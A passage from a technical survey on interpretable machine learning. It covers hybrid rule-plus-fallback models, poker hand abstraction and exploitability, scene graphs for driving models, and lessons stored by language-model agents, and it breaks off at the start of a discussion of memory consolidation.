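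The bird result also weakens the argument that missing concepts make leakage necessary. A simple classifier given the true values of the 22 concepts reached 84.9%, compared with 47.9% for the strict model and 68.2% for the residual model. Much of the strict model's loss therefore came from errors in detecting the listed concepts, and better detectors could recover it without any unnamed values. For the animals, the true values of the nine concepts gave only 76.2%, so the list did lack information needed for classification.

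Enlarging the unnamed part can also make corrections less effective. Marcou and colleagues increased the number of residual values for the birds from 20 to 500. Without a training penalty like Espinosa Zarlenga's, correcting the concepts then hardly changed the accuracy, because the model could predict almost entirely from the residuals. With the penalty, corrections remained about as effective as with 20 residual values.

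## Leaving uncovered cases to a second model

Another way to handle an incomplete set of patterns is to let readable rules decide the cases they match and a *fallback model*, usually opaque, decide the rest. Unlike a side channel, which mixes readable and unreadable information within a single decision, this split would let the guard in building B tell at each door whether a rule or the fallback chose the action. The owners could also count how often each was used.

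### Rules first, fallback second

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) introduced *hybrid rule sets*, which apply two short sets of rules before an existing opaque model. One set identifies positive cases and the other identifies negative cases. In an example about heart disease, one rule classifies patients under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178 as ill. Another classifies patients over 40 as healthy if their chest pain is not of a certain type. If a case matches rules from both sets, it is classified as positive. A 38-year-old with low cholesterol matches none of the rules in the example, so the opaque model classifies that patient.

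Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, give the formal definitions. A rule *covers* a case if the case meets all the rule's conditions, and a set of rules $R$ covers a case if at least one of its rules does. The *transparency* of the combined model is the share of all $N$ cases that the rules decide:

$$\mathcal{E}(R) = \frac{\text{number of cases that } R \text{ covers}}{N}$$

This is the coverage of the rule set and, like transfer cover, it doesn't depend on whether the rules are right.

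The training program looks for the rule set that minimizes

$$\Lambda(R) = \ell(R) + \alpha_1\,\Omega(R) - \alpha_2\,\mathcal{E}(R)$$

Here $\ell(R)$ is the share of cases that the rules and the fallback together get wrong, and $\Omega(R)$ is the total number of conditions in the rules. The weight $\alpha_1$ is the penalty for each condition, and $\alpha_2$ is the reward for transparency. The rules decide every case when $\alpha_2$ is very large, while a very large $\alpha_1$ eliminates the rules and leaves every case to the fallback. The program needs the fallback's answers on the training cases but no access to its inner workings.

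### A calculation with 1,000 cases

Suppose the rules cover 600 of 1,000 cases and are right in 90% of them, while the fallback is right in 95% of the other 400. The designers then add rules for another 200 cases, but these rules are right only 75% of the time. If the fallback stays at 95% on the remaining 200 cases, the results are:

| Cases covered by rules | Rules right | Fallback right | Total right | Accuracy |
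|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 540 | 380 | 920 | 92% |
| 800 | 690 | 190 | 880 | 88% |

The extension makes 200 more decisions readable and produces 40 more errors. If the new rules have four conditions and $\alpha_1 = 0.001$, the objective changes by $0.04 + 0.004 - 0.2\,\alpha_2$, so the program selects the extension only if $\alpha_2$ exceeds 0.22. The designers must therefore be willing to accept more than one extra error for every five extra readable decisions.

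The fallback's accuracy may fall below 95%, because new rules often take over the easier cases. If the fallback would have been right in all 200 cases that the rules took over, its 20 errors are all among the 200 it keeps, so its accuracy on those is only 90%. The total then falls to 870. The change in overall accuracy depends only on how the new rules and the fallback compare on the cases that the rules take over.

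For the same reason, we can't tell from the 92% figure how many extra errors came from making the first 600 decisions with readable rules. If the fallback would also have been right in 90% of those cases, the rules caused no extra errors, but if it would have been right in 95%, they caused 30.

### How much rules can take over

Wang measured what share of cases rules could decide without reducing accuracy. It was about 90% for predicting credit card defaults, 65% to 82% for predicting whether released prisoners reoffend, 43% for classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and only 10% to 26% for predicting hospital readmission of diabetes patients. None of these models had more than five rules. On data from a survey of young people's exposure to violence, a short list of rules could decide about 70% of the cases with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond that, accuracy fell quickly while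 the number of rules rose.

A rule can be easy to read and still be a poor reason for a prediction. Wang also built a model to predict which online appeals for medical costs would fail, and one of its rules predicts failure for every appeal launched in June. Seven rules decided 82% of the cases, but overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 96% for the neural network alone. The rules used only what was known when an appeal started, while the network also used data from the appeal's first week.

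In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) compared four ways of building such models. They found that the transparency of hybrid rule sets was hard to control, because repeated training with the same settings could produce very different levels. Companion rule lists, which Pan, Wang and Hara proposed in 2020, let the second model take over after any rule in an ordered list. One list therefore offers several levels of transparency, but these levels also varied between runs.

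The other two methods are versions of the researchers' own HybridCORELS, which lets the user set a minimum transparency and searches systematically for the best rules that reach it. One trains the fallback first, so the rules can correct its known mistakes. The other trains the rules first, then trains the fallback with extra weight on the cases the rules don't cover. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), HybridCORELS can certify that the readable part is optimal, but the certificate does not extend to the fallback.

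The three datasets covered reoffending among 6,150 defendants in Florida, the incomes of 48,842 people, and the employment of about 203,000 people in Texas. Each method worked with three types of fallback. For each method, Ferry and colleagues plotted the *frontier*, the best accuracy achieved at each level of transparency. The HybridCORELS frontiers matched or beat the others in almost all cases. On the income and employment data, rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy compared with the opaque model alone. The table shows one employment model from each method.

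| Method | Rules | Cases decided by rules | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion rule list | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, fallback first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

On the reoffending data, the rules-first version was more accurate on new cases than the opaque model alone. One such model has three rules, each combining age with the number of earlier crimes. One rule predicts that people aged 30 or over with no earlier crimes will not reoffend. The rules decided 42.7% of the cases, and overall accuracy was 68.1%. Ferry and colleagues attribute the improvement to a regularizing effect, because an opaque model can fit noise in the training data where a simple rule is enough. Their theory predicts a best level of transparency between 0 and 1, but they warn that its bounds are too loose to locate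 that level in practice.

More recent work uses chains of small trees. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), each branch of a decision tree ends in either an answer or an instruction to defer. Deferred cases go to a second small tree and possibly to further trees, and those still deferred after the last tree go to an opaque model. One example, for a bicycle-hire dataset, has two trees with 13 end points between them.

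These chains came close to the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees, while sending at most 25% of cases to the opaque model. On one dataset, they scored 91.0%, the same as XGBoost, while a single tree without deferral scored 88.9%. On a harder dataset, they scored 79.7% against XGBoost's 82.8%. When they deferred about 40% of cases, they were within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets. Earlier hybrid methods could match this only by deferring most cases. The fallback isn't always worth having. On the income data, a single readable tree scored 86.0% and XGBoost 87.0%.

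Heile and colleagues also found that the opaque fallback's error rate on deferred cases can be more than ten times the readable model's error rate on the others. The 1,000-case example, in which the fallback is more accurate than the rules, may therefore overstate the fallback's accuracy on deferred cases. The high error rate is partly due to overfitting, because a combined model tends to defer cases where the fallback looked especially accurate in training. To reduce overfitting, Heile and colleagues also train the fallback on cases outside the deferred region, giving more weight to those near its boundary.

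### A solver that declines to answer

A readable component can also abstain when it can't interpret a question. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about driving scenes, such as how many parked cars are behind a certain truck. It stores each scene as a graph of objects, their states and their spatial relations. A symbolic solver translates the question into conditions, selects the objects that meet them, and counts them or reports the requested property. The solver abstains if it doesn't support that kind of question or if several answers remain possible. The system then retrieves relevant facts from the graph and passes them to a language model.

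The researchers tested the system on 5,916 questions about ten scenes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.4-mini as the language model. The "rules only" column is for a separate solver that had a broader set of rules and attempted all five types of question.

| Type of question | Questions | Rules only | Language model only | Solver, then language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
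| Does such an object exist? | 1,678 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 88.8 |
| How many are there? | 1,039 | 51.4 | 65.4 | 75.6 |
| What kind of object is it? | 1,245 | 43.2 | 61.8 | 69.9 |
| What is its state? | 920 | 65.8 | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| Do two objects share a property? | 1,034 | 65.6 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| All | 5,916 | 61.4 | 75.2 | 80.6 |

The rules alone did worse than the language model on every type of question, but putting a cautious solver in front of the language model raised overall accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 77.9%. The solver always abstains on comparison questions, so the small drop in that row must come from variation in the language model or in retrieval.

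The system also reduced the time needed to answer all the questions, by 30% with GPT-5.4-mini (from 35 hours 38 minutes to 24 hours 50 minutes) and by 44% with DeepSeek. These figures exclude the time needed to build the graphs.

Wang and colleagues recorded which component answered each question, but the paper doesn't give the share the solver answered or its accuracy on that share. The share can't exceed 83%, because all 1,034 comparisons went to the language model. If the solver takes almost no time and the questions it answers are typical, the time savings suggest a share of 30% in one test and 44% in the other. These estimates are rough, since the solver was the same in both tests and the two shares should match.

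Abstention works only if the solver can detect which cases it can't handle. The broader solver answered every counting question and got almost half of them wrong. Since it worked from human annotations of the scenes and computers count reliably, it must have counted the wrong objects, perhaps because it misread the question. A solver can misread a question without detecting any problem, just as the rule "closed door: open it" matches an alarmed door like any other closed door. If the solver used a camera instead of annotations, it could also give a wrong count instead of abstaining because the vision system had missed a car.

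### Which cases the rules leave out

Critics can object that this design makes the easy decisions readable and leaves the difficult ones opaque. Wang compares the design to a hospital where a nurse or junior doctor handles textbook cases and experienced specialists see the unusual ones. Unlike a specialist, however, an opaque fallback model can't give a patient reasons when asked, and the patient may want them most in the unusual cases.

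In Wang's survey of young people, a single rule decided 78% of the cases. It applied to those who reported none of the following: that a relative or friend had attacked them with a weapon, that their friends had hit or threatened someone without reason, or that their friends had broken in somewhere to steal. The opaque model decided the cases of those who reported at least one.

The objective discourages rules that cover few cases. A rule that covers $s$ cases can reduce the error by at most $s/N$ and raise transparency by at most $s/N$, so it improves the objective by at most $(1+\alpha_2)\,s/N$ before the penalty for its conditions. With 1,000 cases, $\alpha_1 = 0.01$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, even a rule with a single condition must cover at least ten cases to be worth including. Wang and Lin use a similar minimum to discard rare rules before the search begins. The minimum helps prevent overfitting,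 but it also leaves a problem that affects only five people to the fallback, however serious it is.

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly readable decisions are spread across demographic groups. The measure is the difference between the highest and lowest shares of a group that the rules cover. Suppose the 1,000 cases consist of two groups of 500, and the rules cover 450 people in one and 150 in the other. Transparency is still 60%, but the rules cover 90% of one group and 30% of the other, a gap of 60 percentage points.

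The researchers trained thousands of models with the four methods that Ferry and colleagues had compared, and examined the most accurate ones. In several settings, the gap between groups approached 100 points. It was usually largest when rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of the cases. In the Florida data, hybrid rule sets generally gave African-American defendants readable decisions less often than other groups. For some individuals, the assignment was also arbitrary, because a rule decided their case in about half of the similarly accurate models and the fallback did in the rest.

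When Jabbar Zare and colleagues required HybridCORELS to keep the gap between groups within five points on the training data, the gap also shrank on new cases, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. The requirement did not remove the arbitrary assignments. The researchers have not yet tested whether people in a group understand decisions better when rules cover more of those decisions.

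Designers could adapt this remedy to the objection about unusual cases, for example by requiring rules to cover a minimum share of refused loans. But if no short rule is accurate for those cases, this requirement would produce inaccurate decisions with readable reasons.

Defenders of the design reply that it is better to show where a rule stops applying than to use it where it doesn't fit. In building B, limiting the rule "closed door: open it" to doors without an alarm lowers transparency from 100% to 70% and sends the three alarmed doors to the fallback. The owners would most want an explanation if the robot opened one of these three doors, so the objection still holds. But they now know which three decisions to check, and they can replace the opaque fallback with an instruction to stop and call the guard.

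Ferry and colleagues make a similar argument about certification. Inspectors could approve each rule once, for every case it covers, and a committee of experts could review the opaque decisions individually. At 70% transparency, the committee would still have to review 300 of every 1,000 decisions. It would not see the cases that a rule covers but gets wrong, so the inspectors would have to find those errors when they approve the rules.

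## When merged situations needed different actions: poker and driving

Outside small test worlds, people can seldom calculate how much performance they lose by merging situations that require different actions. Poker is an exception because it has exact rules and a clear standard for perfect play. It is also far too large to solve without merging situations.

### Hands and buckets

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards. Five shared cards then appear, first three, then one, then another. The players bet before the shared cards appear and after each step, and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, put the number of decision points in the competition version above $10^{160}$.

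*Signal Observation Models and Historical Information Integration in Poker Hand Abstraction* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach in poker as abstraction, solving and translation. Designers sort similar hands into buckets and usually allow only a few bet sizes. A program then solves this smaller game. To play the real game, it looks up the bucket for its hand and treats an unfamiliar bet as the nearest size in the smaller game.

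Merging some poker hands loses no information relevant to play. Before any shared cards appear, for example, a hand's strength depends only on the ranks of the two private cards and whether their suits match, so the 1,326 possible hands reduce to 169. But in the last betting round, merging equivalent suits still leaves 2.4 billion combinations of private and shared cards, according to *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Designers therefore also merge hands that are similar but not equivalent.

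Solving the smaller game means finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. These strategies usually involve chance. For example, a player might raise 30% of the time with hands from a certain bucket. When the program uses its strategy in the real game, it chooses actions with the same probabilities for every hand in a bucket, even if a good player would raise with one and fold another.

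The *exploitability* of a pair of strategies $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ measures the damage:

$$\text{expl}(\sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) + \max_{\sigma_2'} u_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2')\Big)$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two players' average winnings, which add up to zero. Each maximum is what a perfect opponent would win from one of the seats. This opponent knows the strategy and uses the full detail of their own cards. In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and choosing all three moves equally often has an exploitability of 0.

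Exploitability is a worst-case measure. A strategy with high exploitability may still beat every opponent it meets, if none of them finds its weakness.

### What an average hides

A simple way to form buckets is to group hands by their average strength, which is the chance of beating a random opposing hand, averaged over the cards still to come. People can easily understand that a hand wins 40% of the time.

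Suppose one card is still to come. A steady hand wins 40% of the time whatever that card is. A drawing hand always wins if the card completes it, which a fifth of the deck would do, and otherwise wins 25% of the time. Its average strength is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$, the same as the steady hand's. But the card tells a player with the drawing hand whether to bet heavily or be cautious, and tells a player with the steady hand nothing. Grouping hands by average strength also merges strong hands that the next card could ruin with others that are safer.

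Adding the standard deviation of strength across the possible cards separates the two hands, since it is 0 for the steady hand and 0.3 for the drawing hand. Abstractions that take such changes into account are called *potential-aware*. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, note that Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that beat top professionals, used a more detailed version that groups hands by their probabilities of moving into each bucket of the next round. This is harder to put into words than an average, because each bucket depends on the buckets of later rounds.

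Even these abstractions leave out how a hand developed. In the last round, no cards are still to come, so they group together hands with the same chances of winning, tying and losing. Fu and colleagues calculated that standard potential-aware methods can distinguish at most 20,687 classes in that round, out of the 2.4 billion combinations. Including the hand's history raises the limit to 639 million. Abstractions with history performed better in their experiments, although Fu and colleagues note that finer resolution doesn't guarantee better play. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) gives general bounds on how much leaving out such information can worsen the resulting strategy.

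### Two rovers with the same average

Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, invented a small betting game called ROVER Trials, in which the effect of merging is easier to follow. Each player secretly receives a rover. Its Power and Grip are whole numbers from 0 to 4, and its Affinity is one of five terrains, which gives 125 possible rovers. Both players pay one chip and bet. The game then reveals the terrain, with all five equally likely, and the players bet again. Unless someone folds, the rover that travels farther wins the pot. Its distance is

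$$\text{Power} + \text{Grip (on rough terrain only)} + 10 \text{ (if the terrain matches its Affinity)}$$

Sand and grass are smooth, while rock, mud and ice are rough. Grip therefore counts on three of the five terrains and the affinity bonus on one, so a rover's expected distance is $\text{Power} + 0.6 \times \text{Grip} + 2$. The bonus adds 2 to every rover's average, whichever terrain it applies to.

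Suppose two rovers both have Power 3 and Grip 0, but one is suited to sand and the other to mud. Both have an expected distance of 5. If the terrain is sand, the sand rover travels 13 and the mud rover 3. If it is mud, the sand rover travels 3 and the mud rover 13. If the two rovers share a bucket, a program has to bet the same way with both, even after it has seen the terrain.

Suppose nobody bet in the first round, the terrain is sand, and the opponent now raises by 4 chips, which this opponent does only with rovers suited to sand. Those rovers travel 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14, all equally likely. Calling with the sand rover wins three times out of five, ties once and loses once. Compared with folding, this is worth

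$$0.6 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 3 \text{ chips}$$

Calling with the mud rover always loses 4 chips. A player who can tell the two hands apart folds the mud rover and calls with the other, gaining 1.5 chips on average. A program that can't tell them apart loses half a chip on average if it always calls, so its best choice is to fold both and gain nothing. The merger therefore costs 1.5 chips on average each time this situation arises.

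Both rovers travel 13 on one terrain and 3 on the other four, so the standard deviation is 4 for each. An abstraction based on the average and standard deviation would still merge them, because it doesn't record which terrain each rover does well on.

### Features named by a language model

Li and Huang's Abstraction Agent, presented in September 2026, uses a language model to find the distinctions that an average leaves out. The model reads the rules of a game, proposes features on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes what 0, 0.5 and 1 mean. In poker, the features included current strength, potential to improve, vulnerability to being overtaken and "blocker value", which is high if the player holds cards that the opponent would need for a strong hand. For vulnerability, 0 means that no hand can overtake this one and 1 means that many could.

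The model then scores every possible hand on each feature, in batches of 20 to 30. An ordinary program removes features that barely vary or nearly duplicate others, which typically leaves about six. It then groups hands with similar scores into buckets using k-means clustering. The method doesn't need a program that calculates winning chances, but solving the resulting game still requires an exact description of it.

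Li and Huang tested the buckets on two poker situations from the public release of Libratus, each with four shared cards dealt and one to come. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to build the abstraction ten times for each situation. The table gives exploitability as a percentage of the pot, so lower is better.

| Shared cards | Buckets | Average strength | Abstraction Agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
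| 7, 9, 9, 10 | 20 | 3.35% | 4.37% | 1.30 |
| 7, 9, 9, 10 | 50 | 1.92% | 1.42% | 0.74 |
| 7, 9, 9, 10 | 100 | 0.98% | 0.36% | 0.36 |
| 10, 6, ace, 7 | 20 | 10.88% | 13.59% | 1.25 |
| 10, 6, ace, 7 | 50 | 5.92% | 4.83% | 0.82 |
| 10, 6, ace, 7 | 100 | 2.56% | 1.02% | 0.40 |

With 20 buckets, the agent's exploitability, averaged over the two situations, was 1.28 times that of average strength. The ratio fell to 0.78 with 50 buckets and 0.38 with 100. Twenty buckets are too few to separate hands well on six features, so sorting by strength alone works better. With 100 buckets, the agent can separate hands by strength and also by how they might change. Its exploitability therefore fell faster than that of average strength as buckets were added. Li and Huang write that average strength gains little from extra buckets, but its exploitability also fell by more than two thirds between 20 and 100.

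Someone could read through 20 buckets more easily than 100, but the named features helped only when there were more buckets.

The next table compares five ways of forming 50 buckets. For "text similarity", the language model described each hand in words and a program grouped similar descriptions.

| Method | 7, 9, 9, 10 | 10, 6, ace, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Random buckets | 13.14% | 36.70% |
| Text similarity | 3.18% | 18.47% |
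| Average strength | 1.92% | 5.92% |
| Abstraction Agent | 1.42% | 4.83% |
| Average strength and its spread | 0.53% | 2.54% |

The best method used only two numbers, both easy to explain, but it needs a poker calculator that goes through every possible last card. The agent works from the language model's estimates instead. It closed about a third of the gap between average strength and the best method, so its additional named features did not make up for less accurate estimates.

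The results also depended heavily on the language model. With Llama-3.3-70B, the agent's exploitability at 100 buckets was 1.07 and 1.36 times as high in the two situations as it was with buckets based on average strength. With Qwen-2.5-32B, it was 1.96 and 3.70 times as high. A weaker model can propose features that have sensible names but produce worse buckets than average strength alone.

GPT-5.5 might have remembered advice from poker books, which is why Li and Huang invented ROVER Trials. In ROVER Trials, the agent's exploitability was 0.92 times that of ranking by expected distance with 5 buckets, and 0.66 times with 30. This is good evidence that the model can derive useful features from unfamiliar rules. But the comparison is easy, because expected distance ignores Affinity and any feature that reflects it has an advantage. Against buckets based on average and spread, the agent's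 ratio was between 0.91 and 1.04, too close to 1 to establish a difference.

For Omaha poker and the tile game mahjong, Li and Huang checked the features and buckets only by inspection, and found that they matched recognized strategic ideas. They did not measure exploitability in these games, so a bucket that looks sensible might still contain hands that need different actions.

They also didn't test whether people understand the abstractions. Their descriptions of the Omaha buckets suggest that people might struggle to. Nine of the 30 buckets have the same description, "low-rank suited coordination holdings", so a reader couldn't tell them apart. Another is described as "unpaired", but one of its representative hands contains three nines. Even with an accurate description, a reader wouldn't know what the program will do, because the solver chooses the betting probabilities for each bucket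 separately.

### Losing more than a player who always folds

These tests covered single situations small enough to calculate exactly. Nobody can compute a perfect opponent for the whole game of no-limit hold'em, so Lisý and Bowling developed a simpler one called *local best response*. Its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, because a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

Local best response has access to the strategy of the program it plays against. It starts by treating all possible opposing hands as equally likely. After each action the program takes, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, based on how often the program's strategy takes that action with each hand. It then chooses the most profitable action, assuming for simplicity that nobody bets again.

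Suppose the pot contains $P$ chips and nobody has bet in this round. If the program would fold to a bet of $a$ chips with probability $f$, and local best response would beat the remaining hands with probability $w$, the bet is worth

$$f P + (1-f)\big(w(P+a) - (1-w)\,a\big)$$

With $P = 10$, $a = 10$, $f = 0.6$ and $w = 0.2$, the bet is worth 4.4 chips. Checking is worth 3 chips if the hand beats 30% of the hands the program might hold. Betting this weak hand is therefore more profitable than checking, because the program folds too often. A program that merges hands is prone to such mistakes because it has to fold equally often with every hand in a bucket.

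Lisý and Bowling tested four programs that used card abstraction. Two were the University of Alberta's competition entries from 2013 and 2014, and the others, Slumbot and Act1, came second and third in the main 2016 competition. Losses are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who always folds loses 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750.

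| Program | Largest measured loss per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Always folding | 750 |

Allowing for statistical error, Lisý and Bowling concluded that each of these programs could lose over 3,180 per hand, more than four times the loss from always folding. Yet the top three programs of 2016 differed by less than 24 per hand in matches against each other. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot but lost to it in direct play. Programs with similar weaknesses may not expose them in each other, so competition results were a poor measure of how much merging situations hurt their play. Lisý and Bowling could not test the 2016 winner, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

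Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, attributes the losses to translation, the step in which a program interprets a bet that its smaller game doesn't contain. The results for the 2014 Hyperborean don't fit this explanation. It lost 4,789 per hand even when local best response used only bet sizes from the program's smaller game, so no translation was necessary. Lisý and Bowling attribute these losses to the card abstraction.

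Translation does explain the result for another program, which distinguished all cards but only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all remaining chips. Local best response lost 536 per hand against it when restricted to those bets, but won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 options. Keeping every detail of the cards had left room for very few bet sizes, which made the program vulnerable to bets of other sizes.

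DeepStack, which Schmid helped to develop, works out a new strategy at each decision instead of solving one reduced version of the whole game in advance. It looks only a limited number of moves ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of the positions beyond. In work published in 2017, it became the first program to beat professional players at no-limit hold'em. Schmid's description of methods based on abstraction as "now mostly obsolete" fits playing from a fixed abstract strategy better than it fits abstraction in general. Libratus and Pluribus still used buckets, and *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) combines look-ahead with an abstraction that a network learns. These changes improved play but didn't make the programs easier to interpret.

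### When a finer abstraction plays worse

In games against an opponent, splitting a bucket to fix a bad merger can make the strategy worse, an effect known as *abstraction pathology*. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated this in Leduc hold'em, a game played with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins; otherwise, the higher private card wins.

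The researchers solved versions of the game in which both players used the same abstraction, then calculated how much the first player's strategy could lose in the full game. All these abstractions record the shared card only as a match or no match. Losses are given in thousandths of the standard first-round bet.

| What both players distinguish in the smaller game | Exploitability per hand |
|---|---|
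| No private cards | 755.8 |
| King, or jack-or-queen | 272.2 |
| King, queen and jack | 359.9 |

Distinguishing jacks from queens increased exploitability by about a third. The finer abstraction still allows the better strategy, but the solver doesn't produce it. The solver computes a strategy that does well against an opponent limited to the same abstraction, which may not be the one that does best against a real opponent.

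A smaller game from the same paper shows how this happens. One player chooses row A or B, the other chooses a column, and the table gives the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the smaller game contains only row B and column c. The solver has to choose B, which earns at least 5 in the full game whatever the opponent does. If the designers add row A but leave the opponent with only column c, the solver switches to A, because A earns 8 against c and B earns 5. In the full game, the opponent can answer A with column d, and the row player gets nothing. Adding row A let the solver exploit a weakness that the real opponent doesn't have.

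Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's abstraction can't make that player's strategy more exploitable if the opponent's side of the game is left unmerged. Against such an opponent in Leduc, the first player's exploitability was 69.0 with jacks and queens merged and 55.2 with all three ranks separate. But the opponent's side of a large poker game is usually too big to leave unmerged, so the guarantee usually doesn't apply. Schmid notes that larger abstractions have still tended to produce stronger programs in practice, so it makes sense to keep refining abstractions and test each refinement.

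The building B robot doesn't have this problem, because doors don't adapt to its strategy. Adding a condition about alarms can't make it learn to exploit a weakness the doors don't have.

### How much of a traffic scene to describe

Nobody can calculate a perfect opponent for traffic, so researchers compare how well a system drives with different descriptions of the scene. In *GraphPilot*, Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada (2025) made this comparison using *scene graphs*, which describe objects and their relations. They gave the graphs as text to driving models that also receive sensor data and instructions such as "turn left at the intersection".

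The graphs have three levels of detail. The full graph contains vehicles, pedestrians, lanes, roads, junctions, traffic lights and signs. The road-level graph merges lanes into roads and drops relations that depend on individual lanes. The actor-only graph keeps only the road users and their relations, such as which vehicle is ahead or close by. It contains no traffic lights or stop signs.

The main tests used a model called LMDrive in a driving simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. In one test, the model received graphs only while driving, and in another, only during training.

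| Graph | Score, graph only while driving | Score, graph only in training | Average length in tokens, as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40.6 | 43.6 | 437 |
| Road-level | 41.0 | 46.2 | 370 |
| Actor-only | 43.0 | 51.8 | 69 |
| None | 42.9 | 41.5 | 0 |

The scores for graphs used only while driving are averages over four text formats and three ways of writing the prompt. On average, even the actor-only graph did not improve on the original model with no graph, although some combinations of format and prompt helped. Using graphs in training made a larger difference, and the score rose as the graphs became coarser.

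In these experiments, the model received the graph in addition to its sensor data, so a traffic light missing from the graph could still influence its driving. The results therefore don't show that a car can safely ignore traffic lights. Unlike the driving model, a poker program that merges two hands has no other source for the difference between them.

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether the relations themselves contributed to the improvement. Training with the same prompt but an empty graph gave a score of 44.1, slightly higher than with the full graph. Listing only the road users gave 46.0, and adding their relations raised this to 51.8. Relations seem to help, but the full graph contained them too and did no better than an empty one. Its extra detail may have hurt performance, or its text may have been too long, at more than six times the length of the actor-only version. The experiment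 doesn't separate these explanations.

The score of 51.8 may also overstate the advantage of the coarse graph. It comes from the best of six combinations of text format and prompt for actor-only graphs, and the other five scored between 45.5 and 47.9. The researchers then tested the full and road-level graphs only with that combination, which might not have been the best one for those graphs.

Other driving models also improved with actor-only graphs in training, though not in every format. BEVDriver scored 48.9 after extra training without graphs and between 42.2 and 56.1 with them, depending on the format. SimLingo improved from 87.4 to at best 88.9 on a different test. In a test on recorded real traffic, another model's predicted paths entered non-drivable areas less often after training with graphs than after equal training without them, but its collision measure rose from 0.195 to 0.227.

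The graphs for the simulator experiments came from the simulator's records, so they contained no errors from a vision system. A car that needed graphs while driving would have to detect the objects and relations itself, which is one reason to use them only in training. But people then have no graph to read when the car makes a decision. Schmidt and colleagues found that small networks could recover the relations from LMDrive's internal values with up to 80.3% accuracy when LMDrive had been trained with graphs, compared with 77.7% when it had not. This suggests that graph training taught LMDrive slightly more about the relations, but it doesn't show which relations caused the car to brake or turn.

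## Lessons and skill libraries kept by language-model agents

Schmidt and colleagues gave their driving models scene descriptions from a simulator. Agents built on language models can also write their own descriptions, including lessons about what worked in earlier tasks. In such an agent, a language model repeatedly reads the task and the latest observation as text, chooses an action and reads the result. The model's weights normally stay fixed, so it carries nothing over to the next task unless another part of the system saves the information.

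An agent can save the full record of a task, known as a *trajectory* or *episode*. It can also write a criticism of one record, or compare many records and extract a shorter general rule. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, call these storage, reflection and experience. They write the agent's choice of action as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

where $I$ is the fixed instruction, $o_t$ is the current observation and $m_t$ is what the agent has retrieved from memory. The weights $\theta$ don't change, so anything the agent learns has to reach it through $m_t$.

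Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen fails to heat a tomato because it never picked the tomato up, and later heats an apple after picking it up. The language model could use the two records to write the lesson "pick up an object before heating it". If the next task is to heat an egg, a search program compares it with the stored tasks and copies the lessons from the most similar ones into the model's prompt. A *skill library* works the same way but stores code, such as a function that tests whether a number is prime.

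Anyone can read these lessons, but they are less simulatable than a decision tree because the model may misapply or ignore them. Reading a lesson also doesn't tell us whether the agent ever uses it in another task, or whether it will still be correct after many revisions. Many language-model agents revise their lessons after every task, whereas learning in the visual pattern library of Jian and colleagues changed only the patterns' weights.

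### Rewriting the same lessons again and again

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied *consolidation*, the rewriting of single episodes into general lessons, in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. Their tests included simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and tasks in everyday apps (AppWorld).

The researchers gave a language model records in three ways. In the one-pass condition, the model read all the records together and wrote its lessons once. In the grouped condition, it wrote lessons for each type of task separately, and the researchers combined them. In the streaming condition, it received a few records at a time and revised its lessons after each batch, as an agent in continuous use would.

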